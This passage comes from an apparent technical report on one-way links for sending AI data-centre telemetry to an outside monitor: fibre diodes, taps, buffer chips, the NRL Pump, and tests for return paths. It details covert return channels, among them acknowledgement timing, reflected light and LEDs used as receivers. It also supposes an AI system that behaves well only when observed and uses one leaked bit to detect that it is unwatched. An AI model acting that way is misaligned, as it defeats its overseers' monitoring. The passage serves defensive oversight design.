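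Gigabit Ethernet over the same cable uses all four pairs in both directions at once. Each port subtracts its own outgoing signal from the voltage it measures on the pair, and the remainder is the incoming signal. No pair carries only the monitor's transmissions, so cutting one makes the link fail or drop to a lower speed instead of making it one-way. Scott describes a network connection as two cables, one to transmit and one to receive, which is true of the fibre he used but not of gigabit copper. The $70 diode avoids the problem by using copper only to reach the converters and fibre between them.

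Automatic pair swapping makes it doubtful that even the slower kind of copper link can be kept one-way. Engineers once needed a crossover cable to connect two similar devices, so that each one's transmit pair met the other's receive pair. Most modern ports do this themselves. If a port detects no link, it swaps its transmit and receive pairs and tries again. On a cable with only one pair left, the monitor's port could therefore start transmitting on the pair meant for telemetry, and the AI system's port could switch to receiving on it. An administrator can usually turn swapping off, but the direction of the link then depends on a software setting, which is what the operator wanted to avoid.

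A serial line is slower still but much easier to understand. RS-232, an old standard for connecting computers to simple devices, sends data one bit at a time and has separate wires for transmitting and receiving. Jones and Bowersox, in *Secure Data Export and Auditing using Data Diodes*, chose it in 2006 for voting systems, where officials need to publish results without exposing the machine that counts the votes. They wanted someone with only basic knowledge of electronics to be able to check that the device could not carry data the wrong way. They rejected Ethernet and USB because both rely on two-way exchanges at a low level, even when a program only sends data. They also rejected fibre, because an observer can hardly tell which way the data flows without taking the device apart. According to Jones (2006), Bowersox built and tested the prototypes.

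Their objection to fibre is serious for AI monitoring. If the operator and the monitor distrust each other, both may want to inspect the link, and they may prefer a slow device that both can understand to a fast one that only a specialist can check.

Leaving out the return wire doesn't make a link one-way if software controls what each pin does. Farinha (2015) found this while working on *Grokya*, a master's thesis about a home server for personal data. He used two Raspberry Pis, which are small, inexpensive computers. One was on the Internet, and the other stored the private data. He wanted data to flow only into the private computer, even if an attacker took over both machines. His first prototype had a wire from the public computer's transmit pin to the private computer's receive pin, plus a shared ground wire. It carried data as intended, but he then realised that software could reassign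 the pins on both computers, so that the private computer transmitted and the public one received over the same wire.

For the second prototype, Farinha put a CD4050 chip in the middle of the wire. This chip is a buffer, which reproduces its input voltage on its output. It does not pass signals from output to input, and no software on either computer can change this. To test it, he swapped the transmit and receive roles on both machines, and no data got through. The test covered ordinary serial signals but not subtler electrical effects. For telemetry, the builder would have to turn the chip around so that its input faced the AI system and its output faced the monitor.

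Farinha chose a wire partly because he expected fibre to be too expensive for a consumer product, although Scott's $110 parts list came out in the same year. The wire is slower than fibre. Farinha ran it at 115,200 bits a second and detected no errors. A serial line usually uses ten bits to send each byte, so this is about 11.5 kilobytes a second, or one gigabyte a day. If each record is a 32-byte fingerprint and an 8-byte time, the line could carry almost 300 records a second. Even nacicankaya, who writes about whole data centres, thinks one wire would be enough for a stream of fingerprints and times.

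### Taps and mirror ports

The links described so far carry a feed that the operator's software has prepared. A tap instead copies traffic already passing over one of the operator's working connections, which gives the operator's software less control over what the monitor sees. Some taps prevent the monitor from reaching the operator's network about as well as a diode does, but others create a new path into it.

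A passive optical tap is an unpowered splitter, the same kind of part as in the $70 diode. Once installed in a fibre, it sends most of the light on to its destination and the rest to the monitor. Copying both directions of an ordinary two-strand link takes two splitters. The tap has no transmitter or software, so an intruder has nothing to reprogram, but light from the monitor's end could still leak backwards through it.

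The operator pays for a passive tap with a weaker signal. If a fraction *f* of the light continues to its destination, the loss on the working link, in decibels (dB), is

L = −10 log₁₀ *f*.

A splitter that passes 90% of the light weakens the signal on the working link by about 0.46 dB, plus up to roughly 0.3 dB for imperfections in the splitter and its joints. The monitor gets the other 10%, which is 10 dB weaker than the original. With a 95/5 split, the working link loses about 0.22 dB before those imperfections, but the monitor's copy is 13 dB weaker than the original.

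These losses matter because fast links have little light to spare. In Meta's data centres, measured received power varies widely between links. From this, nacicankaya concludes that even half a decibel of extra loss would noticeably raise the number of failures across a large fleet, and so favours the 95/5 split where it is feasible. That split leaves the monitor with a very faint signal. At 400 Gbit/s, a sensitive receiver may be able to read it without an amplifier, but the coming 1.6 Tbit/s links will probably need one.

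Many short links inside AI clusters use multimode fibre, a cheaper type with a wide core. Passive taps do not suit it because the working link has almost no margin for losing light, and no suitable amplifier exists for the monitor's copy. An operator could use single-mode fibre and transceivers on these links instead. nacicankaya estimates that this would add about 0.1% to the data centre's total cost if the operator ordered the right parts from the start, and about 1% if it replaced them later.

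Passive taps don't work on the fast copper links inside a rack. A device would have to decode the electrical signal and send it out again, or the switch maker would have to change its chip. Either approach needs a manufacturer's cooperation, and nacicankaya expects it to take at least a year before production could begin.

A powered tap sits in the middle of a connection, receives the traffic, copies it for the monitor and retransmits it. Because it retransmits the traffic, it can also change it. For connections between a data centre and the outside world, nacicankaya considers this an advantage, since the tap can remove hidden messages by adjusting the timing of packets and rewriting their headers. However, whoever controls the tap's programming also has a write path to the AI system. If the monitor supplies the tap or can update it, a diode on the cable from the tap to the monitor would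 block remote commands but not a harmful instruction already in the tap. The operator would need to inspect the tap's design and control every update.

A powered tap can also interrupt the service when it breaks. nacicankaya estimates that a unit producing 50 billion tokens a day at $2 per million earns $100,000 a day, and that a failed tap on its only connection would stop all of that income. The equipment itself costs little compared with a data centre. Even with 100 times the estimated traffic, powered taps for a data centre of 200,000 chips would cost about $885,000, including the processors that fingerprint the traffic. This is around 0.01% of the $9.3 billion that Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates as the cost of xAI's Colossus 1.

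A mirror port is the cheapest way to copy traffic, because many network switches already have the feature. But the monitor connects to an ordinary port with a working receiver, so only the switch's settings and software determine what happens to any packets the monitor sends. The copy may also be incomplete, because the switch discards packets when the copied traffic exceeds the port's capacity.

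The operator can make the link one-way by putting a data diode between the mirror port and the monitor. The switch selects which traffic to copy, and the diode stops the monitor from sending anything back. Somebody with access to the switch could still change what the monitor receives, so this setup protects the operator better than it protects the monitor.

### The options compared

The costs below cover parts only, and the figures for cables and chips are rough.

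| Method | What enforces direction | What could reverse it | Usable speed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commodity fibre diode | No fibre from the monitor's transmitter | Someone moving the fibres; possibly light leaking back through the splitter | 1 Gbit/s link; about 620 Mbit/s in reliable transfers | About $70 |
| Commercial gateway | Optical modules that can only transmit or only receive | Someone replacing the modules or adding another connection | 1 to 25 Gbit/s for OPSWAT's product | From less than a business trip to over $100,000 |
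| Copper Ethernet with one pair cut | The missing pair, if pair swapping is off | Pair swapping at both ends | Up to 100 Mbit/s | A few dollars |
| Serial wire alone | Software settings for the pins | Software on both computers | 115,200 bit/s as tested | A few dollars |
| Serial wire with a buffer chip | The chip | Someone rewiring or replacing the chip | 115,200 bit/s as tested | A few dollars |
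| Passive optical tap | No transmitter in the tap | A light source at the monitor's end | Same as the tapped link, if the monitor's receiver is sensitive enough | Splitters are cheap; receivers and processors cost far more |
| Powered tap | Its circuits and programming | Faulty or malicious programming | Up to 400 Gbit/s in existing products | About $5,000 per processor and $450 per transceiver |
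| Mirror port | Switch settings | An administrator, an intruder or a software flaw | Up to the speed of the port | Nothing extra if the switch has the feature |

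## Sending telemetry without replies

A one-way link carries no replies, so the sender gets no confirmation that its data arrived. Ordinary network software uses replies to find the receiver, adjust the sending speed and resend lost data. The operator and the monitor have to arrange substitutes for these functions before the link goes live, and the substitutes only partly make up for the missing replies.

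### What stops working

Before a computer can send a packet over a local network, it needs the hardware address of the receiver's network card. It normally gets this by broadcasting a request and waiting for a reply, a procedure called the Address Resolution Protocol (ARP). Westmacott (2003), in *Unidirectional Networking*, tried to send the word "Hello" over a one-way fibre. The sender requested the address three times and the receiver replied each time, but the replies could not get back, so the message was never sent. After he entered the receiver's address in the sender's table by hand, the message went through in a single packet. A sender can also avoid ARP by broadcasting its data to every machine on the link. Looking up a computer by name also requires a reply, so the sender needs numerical addresses or a fixed list of names.

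Losses are harder to deal with. On a two-way connection, TCP numbers the data, the receiver acknowledges what it gets, and the sender retransmits anything that goes unacknowledged. The receiver also reports how much room it has, so the sender can slow down if necessary (flow control). One-way links use a simpler protocol, UDP, which sends each packet independently and without acknowledgement, so the sender can't tell whether it arrived.

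The monitor can't ask follow-up questions over the link, so the monitor and the operator have to decide in advance what to send and how often. Any later request has to go through the operator's staff.

### Detecting and repairing losses

Numbering the packets lets the monitor detect most losses. If packet 4,815 arrives straight after packet 4,812, two are missing. This doesn't work for the last packets in a batch, because no later packet arrives to reveal the gap. To catch those losses, the sender can transmit a heartbeat, a short message sent at fixed times with the latest sequence number. Heartbeats also let the monitor distinguish a failure from a quiet system, because they stop only when something has failed. For a file, the sender can finish with a hash, a short fingerprint of the whole file, which the receiver compares with a hash of what it received.

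To repair losses, the sender has to transmit spare data in advance, because it can't learn which packets were lost. The simplest method is to send everything twice. Forward error correction adds less traffic. In its simplest form, the sender compares packets A and B bit by bit, writes 0 where they match and 1 where they differ, and sends the result as a third packet. The receiver can then rebuild A or B from the other two packets. Stronger codes work on larger groups. For example, if the sender adds 32 repair packets to 128 data packets, the receiver can rebuild the data from any 128 of the 160. This adds 25% more traffic, compared with 100% for sending everything twice.

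Anton, Csereoka and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Syslog Message Security and Reliability over Unidirectional Fiber Optics*, sent system logs over a low-cost diode. They found that repeating messages could make up for lost packets, but was necessary only when the link was congested. Their encryption requires both ends to stay perfectly synchronised, which prevents an intruder from replaying old messages. However, if the receiver falls out of step, it can't signal the sender to start again, because the link carries no replies.

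### How often transfers fail

Story and den Besten ran the most thorough public tests. They connected two small Linux computers through their $70 diode, sent 1 Gbit (125 megabytes) of random data at a time, and compared hashes of the data sent and received. They made 10,000 transfers with each configuration and repeated some of the tests on a pair of Mac minis.

The researchers began with a minimal program of their own, which had no protection against loss and recorded which packets went missing. A single lost packet made a transfer fail. On Linux, 99.99% of the lost packets had crossed the fibre and reached the receiving computer. The operating system holds incoming packets in a buffer until a program collects them. If the program is too slow, the buffer overflows and the system discards new packets. Of 18,484 failed transfers, all but eight involved an overflow.

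The best remedy was therefore to make the receiving program more responsive. When a single thread (one sequence of instructions) both collected packets and wrote out the data, it could not collect packets while writing, and only 32.62% of the transfers succeeded at 500 Mbit/s. When a second thread did the writing, all 10,000 succeeded. Larger packets also helped on Linux, because the program had fewer to handle. At full speed, 9.85% of transfers succeeded with 1,472 bytes of data in each packet, and 99.95% with 65,507 bytes. Enlarging the buffer from 213 kilobytes to 8.4 megabytes raised the success rate for the smaller packets to 99.99%, but this requires administrator privileges on Linux.

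Sending more slowly did not always make transfers more reliable, although earlier work had recommended it. The single-threaded program that failed two times in three at 500 Mbit/s succeeded 99.61% of the time with no speed limit. On the Macs, larger packets sometimes made transfers less reliable. Macs also discard outgoing packets when the network is not ready for them, so every Mac transfer without a speed limit failed. Anyone building a link should therefore test the settings on the machines that will run it.

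Story and den Besten then tested three existing programs on Linux. Netcat is a general-purpose tool that comes with Ubuntu, while UDPcast and lidi both offer forward error correction. Story and den Besten also wrote a fuller program, pydiode, which can send each chunk of data more than once.

| Program and settings | Transfers that succeeded | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| netcat | 93.89% | 2.07 s |
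| Minimal program, second thread, 500 Mbit/s | 100% | 2.45 s |
| UDPcast, no error correction, 750 Mbit/s | 76.99% | 1.90 s |
| UDPcast, 32 repair packets per 128, 750 Mbit/s | 100% | 3.98 s |
| lidi, 2% repair data (default) | 99.29% | 1.11 s |
| lidi, 50% repair data | 100% | 1.61 s |
| pydiode, each chunk once, no speed limit | 99.62% | 1.21 s |
| pydiode, each chunk twice, no speed limit | 100% | 2.35 s |

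UDPcast and lidi were both unreliable with their default settings and needed a large amount of error correction to become reliable. If the receiving program is too slow, an overflow can remove many neighbouring packets at once and use up all the repair data for that part of the file. UDPcast still had failures at every speed with 16 repair packets per 128. Pydiode had no failures at any speed when it sent each chunk twice. The minimal program worked without any redundant data, so error correction is useful but not essential.

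Two of the failures would be serious in a continuous feed. Whenever a lidi transfer failed, the receiving program kept waiting until the researchers shut it down. UDPcast's receiver once waited for hours, apparently because it had missed the sender's opening packet. A monitor's program should be able to start reading at any point in the stream, since it can't request that packet again.

Transfers may still occasionally fail at settings that scored 100% in the table. When Story and den Besten tested the minimal program twice with the same settings at 750 Mbit/s, one set of 10,000 transfers had no failures and the other had one. If each transfer fails independently with probability *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in 10,000 is (1 − *p*)^10,000. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.0003, so at 95% confidence the true failure rate could be as high as about 3 in 10,000.

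The researchers also tested only two kinds of computer and no commercial products. The survey *Unidirectional Communications in Secure IoT Systems* describes OPSWAT's NetWall USG as delivering data without loss, but vendors publish no figures to support this. Most of the test transfers lasted only a few seconds, while a monitoring feed has to run for months. When they sent much longer streams between the Macs, the operating system crashed after 35, 48 and 71 hours.

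### An illustration: telemetry from 10,000 chips

Suppose, for illustration, that a data centre has 10,000 AI chips and the operator sends 50 readings from each chip every 10 seconds, at 16 bytes a reading. The feed needs

10,000 × 50 × 16 × 8 ÷ 10 = 6.4 million bits a second.

Sending everything twice takes 12.8 Mbit/s, about 2% of what the $70 diode can carry reliably, so the operator can be generous with repetition.

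If each packet holds 1,472 bytes of readings, the doubled feed sends about 1,087 packets a second. A well-written receiving program should keep up easily, leaving only the kind of loss that Story and den Besten could not explain, about one packet in 50 million. At that rate, the feed would lose a packet about every 13 hours on average. But the unexplained losses came in clusters of up to 109 packets, so the feed would lose packets less often and more at a time. The rate is only a rough guide because it comes from much faster transfers.

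Most of these losses would do no harm, because the second copy would arrive. By default, pydiode sends 100 packets and then the same 100 again, so it can survive the loss of 100 packets in a row. If the cluster of 109 losses had been unbroken, it could have removed both copies of up to nine packets. Telemetry is rarely so urgent that the second copy must follow immediately. An operator could send it a minute later, and the feed would survive a brief failure of the whole link.

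If both copies of a packet are lost, the monitor sees a jump in the sequence numbers and can work out from the schedule which readings are missing, but it can't request them. It can check whether its own buffer overflowed. If its own equipment is not at fault, it can't tell whether the packet was lost by accident or the operator chose to leave it out.

The tests can't rule out a worse result. The feed produces 1 Gbit of readings every 156 seconds, so a failure rate of 3 in 10,000 would mean a damaged stretch of readings about every six days. The operator could reduce the harm by storing each day's readings and resending them all at night, without waiting for a request. A day's readings come to about 69 gigabytes, which would take less than 20 minutes to send at 500 Mbit/s.

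### How far to trust the transfer software

The link stays one-way even if this software has bugs, because the sending hardware has no receiver. A bug in the sending program might still lose telemetry or send more than the operator intended.

Story and den Besten counted 1,887 lines of code in pydiode, 7,709 in UDPcast and 3,592 in lidi, which also relies on 887,355 lines of other people's code. If lidi were responsible for keeping the monitor out, somebody would have to examine all of that code. A diode does this in hardware, so the operator can choose a program mainly for speed and convenience. An operator considering lidi may also want legal advice, because its error correction may infringe Qualcomm patents.

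The monitor has more reason to care about the size of the code, because its receiving program has to process whatever the operator sends, and a dishonest operator could exploit a flaw in it. Westmacott considers such an attack close to impossible for someone with no prior knowledge of the receiving computer, because the attacker can't probe it or see whether an attempt worked. But an operator that helped choose the software would know a good deal about it, so the monitor may prefer a short program it can inspect.

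### Letting acknowledgements back: the NRL Pump

Some records are too important to lose. If one database copies its changes to another, for example, a single missing change can leave the copy wrong from then on. The US Naval Research Laboratory (NRL) designed the Pump for such cases. This device lets acknowledgements return to the sender but controls their timing, which makes it a compromise between a diode and an ordinary connection.

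*A Pump for Rapid, Reliable, Secure Communication* (Kang and Moskowitz, 1993) describes a way to send messages from a less secret network to a more secret one. The concern was that a malicious program on the more secret network could use acknowledgements to leak information back. In AI monitoring, the AI system would be the sender and the monitor the receiver, so the concern would be that the monitor could pass information to the AI system the same way.

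The monitor can signal to the sender through the timing of its replies, as a receiver can in message passing between seL4 partitions. A prompt reply could stand for 0 and a late one for 1. A buffer between the two sides helps because it can acknowledge each record without waiting for the monitor. But if the monitor stops taking records, the buffer fills up and can accept a new record only when the monitor removes an old one. The monitor then controls when the sender gets its acknowledgement again.

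The Pump is designed to stop the buffer from filling up. In a monitoring link it would work like this:

1. The AI system sends a record, and the Pump stores it in the buffer.
2. The Pump waits for a random time and then acknowledges the record. The AI system can now delete its own copy and send the next one.
3. Separately, the Pump sends the record to the monitor, and repeats it if necessary until the monitor acknowledges it.
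4. The Pump keeps a running average of the monitor's last *m* response times and uses it to set the average length of the random delay in step 2.

The aim is for the AI system to send records at about the speed at which the monitor takes them. Kang and Moskowitz therefore set the average random delay to

*A* = *H* − *O* − *qs*,

where *H* is the monitor's average response time, *O* is the fixed time that an acknowledgement takes anyway, *q* is the probability that the buffer is full, and *s* is the average wait for a space when it is. If the monitor slows down, *H* rises and so does the delay. When nobody is misusing the system, the delays cost almost nothing, because the sender would have had to wait for the monitor sooner or later.

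Individual delays follow an exponential distribution, so short delays are common, long ones are rare, and there is no fixed maximum. A maximum would help an attacker who controls the sender. If the Pump never added more than 10 milliseconds, for example, the attacker would know that any longer delay came from the monitor.

Some information still gets through. Without random delays, the monitor could send at most 1/*O* bits per unit of time. Kang and Moskowitz estimate that the Pump reduces this to 1/(*nO*), where *n* is the number of records the buffer can hold, assuming *m* is at least *n*. The reduction comes from the running average. To send a clear signal, the monitor has to fill the buffer by replying slowly, but slow replies raise the average, which delays the acknowledgements that carry the signal.

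If an acknowledgement takes one millisecond and the buffer holds 100 records, for example, the limit falls from 1,000 bits a second to 10. At that rate, the monitor could still send a 16-character command in about 13 seconds. As with seL4's timing channels, the command would have no effect unless a program on the AI system's side was already checking for it.

The estimate also rests partly on judgement. Kang and Moskowitz did not fully analyse the case where the monitor varies its average speed without trying to fill the buffer, and wrote only that they "feel" the limit still holds. In a later paper, Moskowitz and Kang found that a standard queueing model underestimates the buffer size needed. The analysis was still developing in 2010, when *Directed information and the NRL network pump*, by Gorantla, Kadloor and colleagues including both inventors, first modelled the pump as a communication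 system with feedback.

Unlike the transfer software on a diode, the Pump is a trusted component. *The Pump* (Kang, Moskowitz and Chincheck) reports that the laboratory went on to build it. *Design and Assurance Strategy for the NRL Pump* (Kang, Moore and Moskowitz, 1997) describes a single box connected to both networks and to an administrator's workstation. The programs that connect the box to each side's applications don't have to be trusted, but the software inside it, which handles data from both sides, does. An intruder who took over that software could presumably send anything back. The designers planned to reduce this risk by separating the parts that deal with each side and by checking the code with a mix of formal proof and testing.

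By 1997 they had studied the Pump in normal operation, but not while it was opening connections, handling errors or recovering from them. The rules for these cases are less strict. If the power fails, the Pump sends all the waiting acknowledgements without completing their random delays. If the connection to the monitor fails, the Pump stops accepting records from the sender, so a monitor could probably also signal to the sender by repeatedly disconnecting. The monitor could also hold up the sending program by refusing to take records, which it could not do over a diode.

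For most AI telemetry, the Pump's extra reliability is probably not worth a return path. A missing temperature reading does little damage, and the sender can repeat more important records many times if the diode has spare capacity. The Pump makes more sense if each record depends on the one before, or if the operator has to delete its own copy and needs to know that another is safely stored.

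## Checking that no path back exists

A working one-way link closes only one route from the monitor to the AI system, and even a tiny amount of information getting through another route can do harm. Jones and Bowersox rejected devices like the Pump for voting machines because a single bit travelling the wrong way could signal to a dishonest machine that nobody was watching. An AI system that behaved well only under observation could use the same bit to detect when it was unobserved.

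An inspector can start with the link, then check the other connections of the computers at each end, their management interfaces, any power and storage that the two sides share, updates and spare parts, and finally the people who run the equipment. Measurements can answer most questions about the link. The later checks depend more on records and trust, and an inspector is probably more likely to find a path back there.

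### Light returning through the splitter

The $70 diode has a faint physical route back, because its splitter joins the monitor's fibre to the loop that feeds the sending converter's receiver. If somebody put a light source at the monitor's end, a little of its light would travel back through the splitter and onto the loop.

Engineers express optical power in dBm, or decibels relative to one milliwatt. A reading of 0 dBm is one milliwatt, and −10 dBm is a tenth of that. If the monitor's source launches *P* dBm and the route back loses *L* dB, the AI system's receiver gets *P* − *L*. To read a signal, the receiver needs at least *S* dBm, its sensitivity. The margin is

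*M* = *S* − (*P* − *L*).

If *M* is positive, the returning light is *M* decibels too weak to read.

Suppose the monitor's converter transmits at −3 dBm and the AI system's receiver needs −20 dBm. The figures in this example are illustrative round numbers, and an operator should replace them with values from data sheets or, better, measurements.

Light can reach the loop in two ways. Some leaks straight across from one output of the splitter to the other. Manufacturers call the loss on this route the splitter's directivity, and a typical value might be 55 dB. More of the light passes back through the splitter towards the AI system's laser, losing half its power (3 dB) on the way. If the laser and its connector reflect a sixteenth of what arrives (a loss of 12 dB), half of the reflected light then passes through the splitter to the loop (another 3 dB), for a total loss of 18 dB.

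| Route to the AI system's receiver | Loss | Margin as built | Margin with one isolator | Margin with two isolators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leak between the splitter's outputs | 55 dB | 38 dB | 68 dB | 98 dB |
| Reflection from the AI system's laser | 18 dB | 1 dB | 31 dB | 61 dB |

An operator who looked up only the splitter's directivity would expect a margin of 38 dB, but the reflection leaves almost none. The AI system's own light provides some protection, because an ordinary receiver would follow the stronger of the two signals. If the system's laser also launches −3 dBm, the loop delivers half of that, −6 dBm, to the receiver, about 30 times the power of the reflection.

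But a dishonest monitor can choose its own laser. At 12 dBm (about 16 milliwatts), its reflection would be as strong as the light in the loop. Even if no data got through, the interference could make the link fail and recover, and a program on the sending computer could read those changes as a slow signal.

An optical isolator is a passive part that lets light through in one direction and blocks most of it in the other. The table assumes that each isolator blocks 30 dB and sits between the splitter and the monitor, inside the operator's locked enclosure. With one isolator, matching the light in the loop would take 16 watts instead of 16 milliwatts. A second would raise that to 16 kilowatts, which would destroy the fibre. Each isolator also weakens the telemetry, perhaps by 1 dB. Isolators work well only over a certain range of wavelengths, so the operator may need a filter to block other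 wavelengths.

Another solution is to remove the optical route. The Fort Fox diode, sold by the Dutch company Fox Crypto, is a sealed box with a transceiver on each side. According to *Fort Fox Hardware Data Diode Security Target* (van Dorsselaer and Wesselingh, 2023), the AI system's light ends at a photodetector inside the box. An electrical signal crosses to the other transceiver, and a separate source produces new light for the monitor, so light from the monitor's end has no path through glass to the AI system. The builder of a cheap diode could do something similar by using a spare converter on the operator's side, with no loop, to light the sending converter's receiver. The monitor's light could then reach only the AI system's laser.

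### Lights that can also receive

A laser meant only to emit light may also be able to sense it. *LaserShark* (Kühnapfel, Schneider and colleagues, 2021) showed that the small indicator lights on office equipment can receive data. These lights are light-emitting diodes (LEDs), which turn current into light. Light shining on an LED also produces a small current, which a processor can sometimes detect.

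The researchers connected LEDs from a desk telephone to a Raspberry Pi and aimed a laser at the LEDs. They sent data at 18.2 kbit/s over up to 30 metres, with no errors in ten transfers of 1,000 bytes each. The rate fell to 13.3 kbit/s at 35 metres, and the link failed at 40. An extra capacitor, which some devices have in the circuit, cut the rate to 200 bit/s but let the link work at 40 metres. Using the processors built into the telephone and two routers, the researchers reached 1,000 to 4,000 bit/s, though only from 30 centimetres away.

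This worked only if the device was already running the attacker's program, usually with system privileges. The laser also needed a clear line of sight, although a glass window would not block it. The LED could not be permanently lit, and it had to be connected to a processor pin that could read a voltage as well as set one. Of 1,394 circuit boards described in the Linux kernel, nearly half (679) had LEDs on such pins.

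Kühnapfel and colleagues recommend rooms that light cannot enter. In a data centre, a cabinet with solid doors would probably do the same job, and an operator can also cover or remove the indicator lights.

The experiment did not involve fibre transmitters. A fibre would carry the monitor's light directly to the AI system's laser, so aiming would be easy, but a circuit would still have to measure the resulting current and report it to software. A more likely sensor is the small photodetector that many laser modules contain to regulate their own brightness. An isolator would weaken the light before it reached the laser or the photodetector, so it is worth fitting even on a diode without a loop.

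Kühnapfel and colleagues also review slower ways to get data into an isolated computer. Two computers can signal each other through changes in temperature, at less than one bit a minute. Loudspeakers can act as microphones, at 10 bit/s over nine metres, and security cameras can pick up infrared signals at 20 to 40 bit/s. All of these work only if the attacker's equipment is nearby or within sight. The operator can rule most of them out by keeping the monitor's computer in another room and letting only the fibre pass through the wall.

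### Testing for a return signal

After calculating the margin, the inspector should run a negative test, which tries to send something the wrong way and should fail. For a splitter-based diode, it could go like this:

1. Send light of known strength through a part with a known loss, to check that the source and the meter work.
2. Shine the source into the monitor's end of the fibre, and measure what comes out of the plug that normally feeds the AI system's receiver. Leave the AI system's laser connected but switched off, so that it still reflects.
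3. Repeat the measurement at other wavelengths, where the isolator may work less well.
4. Reconnect everything, send as much traffic as possible from the monitor's side, and watch the packet counters and link status on the sending computer.

A blank reading shows only that any returning light is too weak for the meter to detect. If the source launches 10 dBm and the meter can't detect light below −70 dBm, a blank reading means that the route loses at least 80 dB. In the example with one isolator, the reflection should lose 48 dB and read −38 dBm. A blank reading there would mean either that the laser reflects much less than the inspector assumed or that something is wrong with the test.

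The inspector learns even less from the traffic test. If no packets arrive, ordinary equipment has failed to get a message through, but a stronger laser or a program that watches for changes in the link status might succeed. Both tests apply only to the parts and connections in place on the day of testing.

The laboratory that evaluated the Fort Fox diode ran a comparable test for electrical signals. Ton (2023), in *Certification Report Fort Fox Hardware Data Diode FFHDD3_1/10*, refers to a "downstream receiver" whose output is unconnected, which suggests that the transceiver facing the monitor still contains a photodetector. To check whether a signal from the receiver could leak into the power supply, the evaluators used a network analyser, which feeds a known signal in at one point and measures how much arrives at another. They spent ten days on such attacks and tested both versions of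 the product. Ton reports that the diode behaved as its maker claimed, but the measurements are in a confidential report, so a buyer can't calculate the margin.

### Everything else the two computers touch

The inspection has to extend beyond the link itself, as Story and den Besten's test rig shows. Their diode carried data in one direction, but an ordinary cable and a campus network also connected the same two computers. Software settings kept the test data on the diode, which the researchers confirmed by watching the activity lights on the converters. If the rig carried a real feed, an intruder on the monitor's computer could bypass the diode and attack the other computer through the cable.

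An inspector should list every socket and radio on both computers and follow each cable to its other end. Shared services also connect the two computers, such as a time server that sets both clocks or a machine that stores both sets of backups. The path can be longer, for example from the monitor's computer to the monitor's office network, then to a vendor's support desk, and from there to the operator.

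Management interfaces need a separate check because the controllers behind them have flaws. If the monitor's computer is in the operator's building, a technician might plug its management socket into the network used by the AI servers' management sockets. An empty management socket doesn't prove that the controller is offline, because some controllers can share the server's main network connection.

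A commercial gateway's settings need protection. Fernández Otero explains that each side of OPSWAT's product has a separate settings database, and that changing either one requires an administrator's password and a USB security key. But if the operator manages both sides from one workstation, that workstation becomes a path between them.

The diode's power supply can be a less obvious path back. The AI system's network card needs incoming light, so the Fort Fox diode has a two-way port on that side and sends light back to the card. This light carries no data from the monitor, but van Dorsselaer and Wesselingh warn that anyone on the monitor's side who could switch the diode's power on and off could use it as a covert channel. A power strip that can be switched over the monitor's network would be enough. The operator should therefore power the diode from a supply that the monitor's side can't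 control.

Shared storage is a more serious fault because it could give the monitor a fast path back. If both computers use the same disks, the monitor's computer may be able to write a file that the AI system later reads. Each side needs its own disks. Separate folders are only a partial remedy, since one side could still fill a shared disk and make the other's jobs fail.

### Updates, spare parts and people

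Updates bring new instructions into the AI system's side. If the monitor wrote the program that collects telemetry, each new version gives the monitor a way to write to that side, even if it arrives by post. The operator should ask for the source code, review it, and build and install the program itself. OPSWAT's customers can compare each package they download with a published hash. A match shows that the file is the one OPSWAT released, but not that it is harmless.

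Controlling updates also protects against faint return paths that the inspector missed. Like the Pump's timing signals, a laser or a change in temperature works as a return path only if a hostile program is running on the AI system's side. Kühnapfel and colleagues assume that a tampered update installs this program. An operator can't easily prove that it has kept such programs out, especially if the AI system itself might write one.

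A repair can reopen a path back, because a replacement transceiver may look the same as the modified one but contain a working receiver. During their experiments, Story and den Besten had trouble with a network port on their Linux computers and switched to a USB network adapter. This was sensible in a laboratory, since the port carried only the control connection, but a similar repair in a deployment could add a part that nobody had inspected. Van Dorsselaer and Wesselingh require customers to protect the Fort Fox diode in storage and transport as well as in use. An operator should protect spare parts the same way and repeat the negative test after any repair to the link.

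People can carry data past any diode. Jones and Bowersox point out that a memory stick moved back and forth between two computers can bring back an infection on each trip. Paper and write-once discs are safer for sending results out, but they thought many election offices would find these too cumbersome and would break the rules by not using them.

Staff at a data centre could face similar pressure. If a monitor's request for a new kind of reading takes weeks, someone may run a temporary cable. The operator can reduce the temptation with a quick procedure for such requests. The monitor could send a short written request, one employee could type in the change, and a second could approve it, with no file or device crossing between the two sides. Nobody should administer the computers at both ends, because an intruder who took over that person's laptop could reach both.

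### What a certificate covers

Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating security products. The vendor describes the product and its security claims in a document called a security target, and an independent laboratory checks the claims. Evaluation Assurance Levels (EALs) run from 1 to 7 and indicate how thoroughly the laboratory checked them. A higher level doesn't mean the claims cover more, so a buyer has to read the security target to learn what the laboratory examined.

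| | Fort Fox diode | OPSWAT NetWall |
|---|---|---|
| Level | EAL7 with additions, certified in September 2023 | EAL4 with additions, as claimed in the 2024 security target |
| What the evaluation covers | The whole box, which contains no software or memory | The sending and receiving programs and the modified optical modules |
| What it leaves out | The power supply and the networks on each side | The web page, command line, settings database, industrial connectors, fibre cards and cable |
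| What it assumes about connections | Diodes pointing the same way are the only connection between the two networks | The product is the only connection between the two networks |
| What it assumes about the site | Protection to the stricter side's standard; power that the receiving side can't control | Secure, controlled premises; honest administrators |

EAL7 requires the vendor to supply a formal model of the security policy, and the Fort Fox diode is simple enough to make this practical. The policy's only rule is that information may flow from the sending side to the receiving side but not back. OPSWAT's product does much more, including repackaging data and loading new settings, so a full formal treatment would be far harder. The two levels differ less in how they address attacks, because both security targets include the same grade of vulnerability analysis, the most demanding in the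 standard.

In the OPSWAT document, Fernández Otero states that the modified sending modules lack the optics and circuitry to receive data, so the AI system's end should have no photodetector for an intruder to reconnect.

Neither evaluation would have found the extra cable in Story and den Besten's laboratory, because both rest on the assumption that no such cable exists. Most of the inspection described above covers matters that are the customer's responsibility under the certificates. Ton calls the Fort Fox diode "critically dependent" on its surroundings. Van Dorsselaer and Wesselingh add that the security claims no longer hold if a customer doesn't follow the manual's procedures.

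Each certificate also applies only to specific versions of a product, so an operator that installs a security fix in a gateway may no longer be running the version that the laboratory evaluated. A diode without software largely avoids this problem, although Fox Crypto still had its product evaluated again after replacing some mechanical and electronic parts. Ton advises customers to decide for themselves how soon they want a new assessment, because methods of attack improve.

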